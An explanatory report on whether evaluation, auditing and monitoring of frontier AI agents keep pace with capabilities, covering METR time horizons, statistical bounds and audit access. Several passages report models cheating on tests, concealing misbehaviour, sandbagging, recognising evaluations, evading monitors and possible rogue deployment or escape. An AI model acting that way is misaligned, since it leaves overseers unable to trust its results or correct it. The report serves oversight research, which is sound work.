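# Whether Testing, Auditing and Monitoring of Advanced AI Are Keeping Pace with Its Capabilities

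## What it means for oversight to keep pace

Oversight of artificial intelligence means understanding what AI systems do and exercising informed control over it. The hardest systems to oversee are frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. A single frontier model can draft a contract, explain a proof and write software. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. A chatbot suggests a fix for a faulty program, while an agent edits the files, runs the program to check the fix and moves on to the next fault.

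*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best AI agents can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so a method that worked well for checking agents a year ago may be of little use now.

### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

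A company about to release a coding agent might give it a few hundred programming tasks and count how many it completes. This is an evaluation, or structured test, of the agent's capability, meaning what it can do. The company might also set a task that has no honest solution and check whether the agent tampers with the scoring program. That would be an evaluation of propensity, meaning what the agent tends to do. Capability results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get the model's best performance, for instance by giving it better tools or more computing time. If elicitation is poor, testers will underestimate what the agent can do. The company reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, which it publishes with the model.

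Suppose the card concludes that the agent could not do serious damage. An audit checks such a claim. It may examine the model or the company that built it, and it may be done by the company's own staff (an internal audit) or by outsiders (a third-party audit). With black-box access, auditors see only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets them see the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, or its internal activity. Auditors can run their own evaluations, but sometimes they mainly check whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support it (METR, 2026). This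 finding leaves open whether the risk was in fact low.

Monitoring begins once the agent is in use. A monitor, often a second AI model, reads the agent's commands as they come and flags or blocks the suspicious ones. It may also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The monitor's catch rate is the share of harmful or disallowed actions that it flags. Monitorability is how well anyone could predict the agent's behaviour, or detect its faults, from the information available to the monitor. It depends on the agent as much as on the monitor, so an agent that stopped reasoning in readable text would become less monitorable even if the monitor stayed the same.

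Developers' own teams do much of this work. Among the nonprofits, METR measures how well agents work on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and Transluce builds tools for examining models. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. Governments have their own bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts incident investigations as part of oversight, along with audits before deployment and monitoring during use.

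METR's list of its model evaluations starts on 17 March 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. In 2026 outsiders began to assess how companies use AI internally, as well as the models they sell. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start a rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. A second exercise ran from August to October.

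### The oversight gap

More oversight takes place now than in 2023, but that does not settle whether it is keeping pace, because the need for it has grown as well. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, separate the quantities involved. Oversight demand is how much oversight is needed. Oversight achieved is how much actually takes place. The oversight gap is the difference:

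oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity, which is not part of the formula, is the ability to achieve oversight. It includes the expertise to understand what is going on and the resources to exercise control, such as staff time and monitoring tools. Chan and colleagues treat it separately because an organisation can have capacity and not use it, whether to save money or through negligence. They wrote about the oversight of AI research and development, but their definitions also apply to a coding agent in any business.

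Review capacity can rise while the gap between the reviews needed and the reviews completed widens. At a hypothetical company, AI agents make 1,000 software changes a week, 200 of them to systems where a mistake would be serious enough to call for human review. The engineers could review 150 of those but review only 120, which leaves a gap of 80. A year later, better tools let the same engineers review 400 a week. But the agents now make 5,000 changes a week, 1,000 of which call for review, and the engineers review only 300 because a release date is close. Capacity and completed reviews have both more than doubled, but the gap has grown from 80 to 700.

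Several of the forces that Chan and colleagues describe increase demand for oversight. Agents produce more work per hour than people do, and each decision carries higher stakes when the next model may be a larger jump than the last. Demand also rises if agents make more errors than the people they replace, and falls if they make fewer. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. If each advance needs the same amount of checking as before, demand for oversight at Anthropic has doubled. If reviewers only double their output, any existing gap between demand and output also doubles, so they would have to more than double their output to keep the gap from growing.

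AI can also add to oversight capacity. Agents leave logs that are easier to audit than human work, and software can watch them continuously in a way that few employees would tolerate. Automation may also free up researchers' time for oversight, although Chan and colleagues point out that researchers could use it to make models more capable instead. Researchers who no longer write code may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. AI can't yet be relied on to build the tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below" a year before, so AI may soon be able to help design tests.

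No one can measure the absolute size of the gap directly, because how much oversight is needed depends on how one weighs safety against cost and delay, and people weigh these differently. Chan and colleagues therefore look at changes in the demand for oversight rather than its level, and they propose fourteen metrics for tracking the overall situation. On this approach, oversight keeps pace when the gap does not grow.

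Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, whereas the oversight gap is the amount of oversight work that is needed but not done. A company that had tests that predict behaviour perfectly but never ran them would have a wide oversight gap and no evaluation gap. A company could also have poor tests and make up for them by reviewing every action its agent takes. In practice, a wide evaluation gap tends to widen the oversight gap, because people then learn less from each test for the same effort.

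### Range, validity and coverage

Oversight of the coding agent can fall behind in three ways: the tests can become too easy to measure its full ability (range), the results can stop measuring what they appear to measure (validity), or people can examine too little of what it does (coverage). Each failure needs a different remedy and would be revealed by different evidence.

Loss of range usually shows up as saturation, the point at which models score so high on a test that it no longer tells them apart or sets an upper bound on their ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states that a completed task sets a lower bound on what the system can do. If the coding agent completes every task, the testers have only that lower bound.

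METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, ran into this problem in 2026. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which predicted success is 50%. A precise estimate requires enough failures on long tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 had too few. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The problem also makes estimates depend more on the analyst's choices. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%,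 while those of older models moved less (METR, 2026).

Testers can restore a test suite's range by adding tasks that the best models often fail and measuring how long people take to complete them, which should narrow the confidence intervals. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, yet *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a test suite with tasks up to four times longer than today's best model can handle lasts about seven months. Tests of monitors can also become too easy, because a monitor that catches every attack in its test set may still miss a subtler one.

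A benchmark can separate models clearly without being a valid measure, and even its units can mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A more serious problem is that scores may not reflect how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

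Differences between how models perform in tests and in use are therefore the evidence to look for. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmarks imply OpenAI's models can handle tasks 33 times as long as those they manage on the company's own work. At Google, the factor is 41. Company work is messier than benchmark tasks, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference, so these factors are better treated as a sign of a large mismatch than as a measurement of it. Here the tests overstate the models' abilities, but tests can also make a model look safer or weaker than it is. A model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better as a result, or it may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) predicted that the gap between evaluations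 and real deployments would probably grow as AI systems took on more complex tasks.

Accurate forecasts of how models behave after release would be the best evidence that the validity of safety tests is catching up. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to make such forecasts. Testers take conversations from earlier deployments, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next reply in each, and check the replies for misbehaviour. The developer can then predict the rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the rate users encounter. This method is harder to use with agents, because a faithful replay may require rebuilding the files and outside services that the agent was changing, and such changes make up most of a coding agent's work.

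Measures of oversight often leave out what was never checked. If a monitor flags 99% of the harmful actions it reads, but reads only a random tenth of an agent's activity, it catches about 10% of the harmful actions. Whole models can also go unmeasured. In 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had no time horizon, and gave limited capacity as one reason some releases go unmeasured. An audit can also rely on limited evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's report.

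Coverage would be slipping if the share of models tested or actions monitored fell, or if serious incidents came to light by accident. It would be keeping pace if that share held steady or rose as agents' total activity, including internal use, grew. But someone has to measure these shares, and AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

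Progress on range can reduce coverage. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, including six runs on each task and human review of suspicious runs. Longer tasks make each run slower and human comparison times more expensive to collect, so an evaluator that extends its tests without adding staff will probably test fewer models.

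## What tests and audits can prove, and what they cannot

Even an evaluator with enough time and staff still has to decide what the coding agent's test results show. If the agent breaks into a test server, the evaluator knows that it can break into a server of that kind, but a failure shows only that the agent did not succeed with the tools, instructions and computing time it was given.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

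One success is enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that it cannot would require ruling out every way of using it, including methods that no one has invented yet. A low test score can accurately measure one set-up but greatly underestimate what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A team working on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools through which a model acts, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

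Developers still have to argue that their models cannot do certain things. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, and *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the premises it needs. Experts work out how someone could cause serious harm with the model, then design proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those plans should also be able to do. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at them, and fine-tuning must reliably bring out the ability if the model has it. The model must not gain the ability while in use. The experts must also be about as good at thinking up harmful plans as the model's users, or the model itself. If any of these premises is false, the model may be dangerous even though every test result is correct. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same approach to cyberattacks, breaking the main claim into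 smaller ones so that readers can check the evidence for each.

Successful results also need checking, because a model may have cheated. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Each exploit proved that the model could find and use such a loophole, but not that it could do the task itself.

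"The model will not do X" is even harder to prove, because it covers every situation the model might meet. Testers sometimes use honeypots, situations in which a model could do harm and apparently get away with it. Misbehaviour in a honeypot shows that the model will misbehave under some conditions, but a model that behaves well may be well behaved in general or may have recognized the test. METR faced this ambiguity with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was reassured that OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

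### How much a clean record rules out

Repeated testing can at least put a number on what remains possible. Suppose that an agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks, where a failure means something serious, such as deleting a customer's files. The chance that it gets through one task without failing is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

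(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all n independent tests, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its true failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate is 0.3%. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could therefore fail up to 3,000 times a day, though the true number may well be zero. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. Greater confidence requires more trials, since the 99% bound is about 4.6/n, where n is the number of trials. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the 95% bound to about 0.47%.

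The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and often they aren't. With METR's six runs per task, a suite of 200 tasks would give 1,200 trials and a bound of 0.25%. But if some feature of a task makes the agent fail, the six runs of that task will mostly succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the testers have only 200 independent trials, and the bound is 1.5%. Writing many small variations on one scenario creates the same problem.

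It also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the graders catch only half of them, the bound doubles.

The assumption that test tasks resemble the tasks the agent will meet in use is the one that most often fails. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses models that behave badly only in response to a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that engineers tested almost entirely in dry weather and sold to someone who lives where it snows. Suppose that a trigger appears in one test task in 10,000 but in one real task in 20, and that the agent always fails when it appears. A run of 1,000 test tasks has a 90% chance of missing the trigger. The testers would then report a failure rate of at most 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day at a million tasks a day, but the agent would fail 50,000 times a day.

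Running more trials raises the chance of finding a rare trigger only slowly. If a trigger appears in a fraction ε of tests, Srivastava's formula shows that testers need ln(1/η)/ε trials to encounter it at least once with probability 1 − η. For a 95% chance, this is again about 3/ε, or 30,000 trials in the example. Better statistical methods cannot make up for the missing data. His lower bound implies that after only 1,000 trials, any method of estimating the failure rate will be off by more than one percentage point on average for some models of this kind.

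These are worst cases, and testers rarely sample at random. They look for failures, so their tasks can be more likely to provoke one than ordinary work is. If they have guessed correctly where to look, a clean record is better evidence than the formula suggests. But Srivastava also shows that someone could plant a trigger that works like a cryptographic key, and a tester without the key could not find it with any practical amount of questioning.

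### What deeper access adds

An auditor with only black-box access must rely on this kind of sampling. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. It compares such an audit to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. Besides white-box access, the paper describes grey-box access, which covers some internal information such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, documents and the company's own test results.

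| What the auditor can see | What it helps to verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | That the model does something on the inputs tried | Its behaviour on other inputs, and the reasons for it |
| Chain of thought, and versions without safeguards | Whether a low score reflects a refusal or filter rather than a lack of ability | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
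| Weights and internal activity, with fine-tuning | Dormant abilities, and weaknesses that ordinary prompts miss | How the company uses the model |
| Training data and code | Where a fault came from, and whether test answers leaked into training | How the finished model behaves |
| Logs and records of computing use | Whether the company ran the tests it reports, and what went wrong in use | Anything the records omit |
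| Staff interviews and decision records | Whether staff follow the written policy | What staff do not know or will not say |

Fine-tuning shows why access to a model's weights matters. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training. An auditor who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has been trained not to use it. Access to the weights also lets auditors compute the model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. Using gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail is usually far more efficient than guessing.

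Internal activity can also provide some evidence of absence. Casper and colleagues describe a model that may flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be adapting its answers to that claim. But the failure of one classifier doesn't show that a better one would fail. The quality of the tool also matters. In Srivastava's analysis, a white-box auditor uses a probe to detect whether the trigger is active. If the probe is right 60% of the time, whether the trigger is present or absent, the auditor needs 25 times as many samples as with a perfect probe to get the same guarantee.

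Testing a model cannot show whether a company followed its own rules before releasing it, so an auditor has to check decision records and interview staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how much they can establish. In a few weeks of testing through an interface, auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not those that take sophisticated elicitation, and they take most of what the company tells them on trust. With several months, samples of logs and interviews across departments, they can repeat some of the company's tests and find out whether it picked only the favourable results, but they could still miss a concealed training run. Ruling that out requires a full account of the company's computing use. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the most demanding kind of audit, designed to catch deliberate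 deception, was not yet feasible.

Direct answers from the developer can help and take much less effort to obtain. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Such answers deserve more trust when someone can check them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it had the unredacted text, so it could examine reasoning that the public could not see.

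Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that with deeper access and more time, evaluators would miss fewer dangerous abilities, and would raise fewer false alarms because they could rerun doubtful tests. This would also increase the risk of leaks and create more work for the developer's staff, but the developer can limit the risk of leaks by letting auditors run white-box tests on its own servers without copying the weights.

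Unlike deeper methods, black-box tests show how the actual system responds, regardless of what is happening inside it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends them as the minimum for any audit for this reason. This advantage holds only if the auditor tests the same system that everyone else uses.

### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that ordinary safety tests cannot confirm that the model being served is the expected checkpoint, or saved version. A company might test one version of a model and release a later one, or a reseller might advertise an expensive model and quietly serve a cheaper one.

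*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways for outsiders to detect whether a provider has substituted another model for the one it advertises. The hardest substitutes to detect were quantized models, which store the same weights at lower precision to save money. The researchers trained classifiers on thousands of text samples from the original and quantized versions, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Asking a model what it is reveals the model family at best, and a hidden instruction can make it give another name. A provider can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Checking the probabilities the model assigns to each word works better, but four of the eleven providers surveyed in March 2025 did not reveal them.

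Later researchers have worked on two difficulties. The first is that a provider may substitute the cheaper model for only a small share of requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies as the hard case. If the share is 1%, an auditor who asks a hundred questions will on average get one reply from the cheaper model. The second is that an honest provider may change the settings or add its own instructions, which alters the replies without changing the model.

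*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed how serious the second difficulty is for coding agents. It applied six existing identity tests to a genuine model running in nine legitimate configurations. Every test wrongly flagged the model as a substitute in at least one configuration, and three did so whenever the model's reasoning mode was switched off. The paper's own method records how the model behaves in each permitted configuration, then rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration can explain all the evidence. Across 44 models, it kept false alarms within the intended limit. Its average score for separating honest services from substitutes was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while no earlier method reached 0.77.

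This is progress against dishonest resellers, but it does less to check developers. For closed models, Lu and colleagues use the developer's own service as the reference, so if the developer changes the model, the reference changes too. To detect such a change, an auditor would have to record the model's behaviour during the audit and later compare the public service with that record.

Secure hardware offers a stronger guarantee. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the developer loads the encrypted weights into a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into, and the auditor loads the tests. The hardware runs the tests and signs a statement linking the results to a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights do. When a user later sends a question, the hardware checks that the weights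 have the same fingerprint and signs the answer. The developer and auditor don't have to reveal the weights or tests to each other, but both have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

The prototype ran a small, quantized Llama model at about 2 words or word fragments a second, while an ordinary graphics processor ran the full-precision model at 202. The same amount of text cost $5.80 on the prototype and $0.12 on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected suitable graphics processors to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times the normal cost, but the technology they examined could not spread a model over several such processors, which the largest models require.

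Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the model's weights. Weights that may be safe behind a strict filter may be dangerous if the filter is loosened or the model is given a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They recommend continuously monitoring the settings and letting audit findings lapse when an important setting changes.

### Arguments that combine tests with safeguards

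Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations should not be the main way to ensure that AI is safe. They say tests could in principle limit the risk of misuse, since evaluators only need to be better than likely attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities. Evaluators could keep that advantage by using fine-tuning and unrestricted models, provided no one steals the weights. They are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own, because these might use abilities that no evaluator had found. Fine-tuning can't reliably expose abilities beyond those of humans, since no one has the examples to train on.

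They also object to relying on early warnings. Several companies' safety plans assume that weaker versions of a dangerous ability will appear well before the ability itself, leaving time to respond. But the two could appear together, or both could appear between one round of tests and the next. And a powerful model trying to escape control might succeed during training or internal use, before any release test.

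The usual reply is that the case for a model's safety doesn't have to rest on tests alone. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) described evaluation as necessary but not sufficient. A developer that can't show that a model is incapable of harm can instead make a control argument, which is that safeguards prevent the harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a system that could do serious harm without its safeguards. Several companies did roughly this in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released models with extra safeguards after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

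Combining testing with monitoring can reduce the number of trials needed. If tests show that an agent attempts something harmful on at most 0.3% of tasks, and a monitor stops 99% of attempts, at most 0.003% get through, or 30 a day instead of 3,000. Catching about 300 attempts in a row is enough to show that the monitor misses no more than 1%. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the attempts that escape the tests are no harder for the monitor to catch. If an agent can hide a harmful act from the graders, it may be able to hide it from the monitor in the same way, and the monitor would add much less protection.

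Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes such a combined argument. In February the company judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be "very low but not negligible", citing its experience with earlier models, tests for dangerous goals, internal monitoring and security controls. It also argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate this evidence and had limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down. These last two points are inability arguments, so that part of the case has the weakness Barnett and Thiergart describe and will get weaker as models improve. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

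The same article describes a more basic failure. Anthropic's case on biological weapons relied partly on filters, introduced in May 2025, that block dangerous answers. Until April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. An auditor who tested the public service would have found the filters working, and would have needed records of which traffic passed through them to find the gap.

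## Capability tests and where they run out

A developer can argue that its model is incapable of serious harm only while the model still fails the relevant tests. During 2026 the best models passed so many software and cybersecurity tests that this argument became hard to make. METR's time horizon is the best-documented case, because METR publishes its method, error bars and corrections.

### How METR computes a time horizon

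METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks that ranged from quick software actions to machine-learning research.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8). Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

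Next, METR gives the model a scaffold and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. The agent then attempts each task in a separate test set six times, within limits on time and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A program scores each attempt, and reviewers look for cheating.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the results. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon, the predicted chance of success P is

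P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and b that best match the agent's successes and failures. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and P is 50%. The number b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

In an illustrative model with h = 16 hours and b = 1, a four-hour task is two halvings below the horizon, so P = 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. A 64-hour task is two doublings above it, so P is 12%. Setting P to 0.8 gives log₂ t = log₂ 16 − ln 4, or about 2.6, so the 80% horizon is about 6 hours. The 99% horizon is about 40 minutes, so a company that could tolerate only one failure in a hundred would have to limit this "16-hour" agent to tasks of about that length or shorter. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the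 result.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. That 50% is an average over tasks of very unequal difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would have helped with only some of the tasks it failed.

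Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster towards the end. But the measured pace depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Its estimate of the horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

### Too few long tasks

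The January update also increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. This gave METR a firmer estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The upper bound of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

The improvement lasted about three weeks. In mid-January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty interval wide enough to include her year-end forecast.

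Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. If each of the five takes a person exactly 16 hours and b is again 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve 2.5 of them on average, one with a 32-hour horizon 3.7, and one with a 64-hour horizon 4.4. A single lucky or unlucky task could therefore make a model's horizon look twice or half as long as it is. METR's human times were also least reliable for long tasks, because it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

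GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating made the problem worse. METR obtained very different results depending on how it treated the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

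The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. It may also have overstated the model's ability, if the model cheated mostly on tasks it was failing to solve honestly. METR believes prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could have obtained different figures from the same model.

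METR had to judge Sol by other means, using benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. That may well be right, but a trend is poor evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it, and early warning depends on detecting such departures.

### What the hours leave out

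The time horizon has several problems that adding more long tasks would not fix. Fithian showed that doubling the horizon does not always reflect the same gain in ability, because among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. The best models' horizon crossed most of that range as it rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the scale. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost in line with the logarithm of human time, so the objection is weaker for current models. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty.

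The human times are another source of error. METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exact, even where it has only a few. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

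In all of these variations the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Multiplying every human time by a constant c adds log₂ c to the base-2 logarithm of every model's horizon, which raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. So the level any one model has reached, which release decisions depend on, is less well established than the speed of progress.

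Developers could also raise their scores by training for the test. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero on tasks of two to four hours partly because there were only six samples in that range, most of them from hacking contests. Because the task descriptions are public, a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on similar contests, without necessarily making it better at other software work.

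Other kinds of work have very different horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people share the chart online, often with the suggestion that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR also rejects that reading. An eight-hour horizon means roughly that, on well-specified tasks that a program can score, an agent can do what a new hire or a freelancer with no background could do in a day. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

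Naam argues that the mismatch with real work is growing. He uses an extrapolation that converts scores on a broad capability index into METR-style horizons, which gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. His central estimate for OpenAI's internal work is about 12 minutes and his estimate for Google's is about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. When he matches the models, the differences are 33-fold and 41-fold. These comparisons are fairer because they don't set one company's best model against another company's workplace.

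Naam's ratios depend on the conversion as well as the benchmark, and he discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to this. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could exceed 80% at any length, and even a very capable model would have an 80% horizon close to zero. Even so, company work includes vague instructions and goals that no program can score, and METR's original suite largely left these out. His figures are a good reason not to infer from a benchmark horizon that an agent can do a day's work unsupervised, but a weaker reason to think it lacks a dangerous ability, since someone misusing it can choose tasks that suit it.

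### METR's longer and less tidy tasks

By the autumn, METR had begun to change what it measured. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, it tested the model on just five tasks over 10 business days (METR, 2026). One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a set of rated arguments to test conceptual reasoning.

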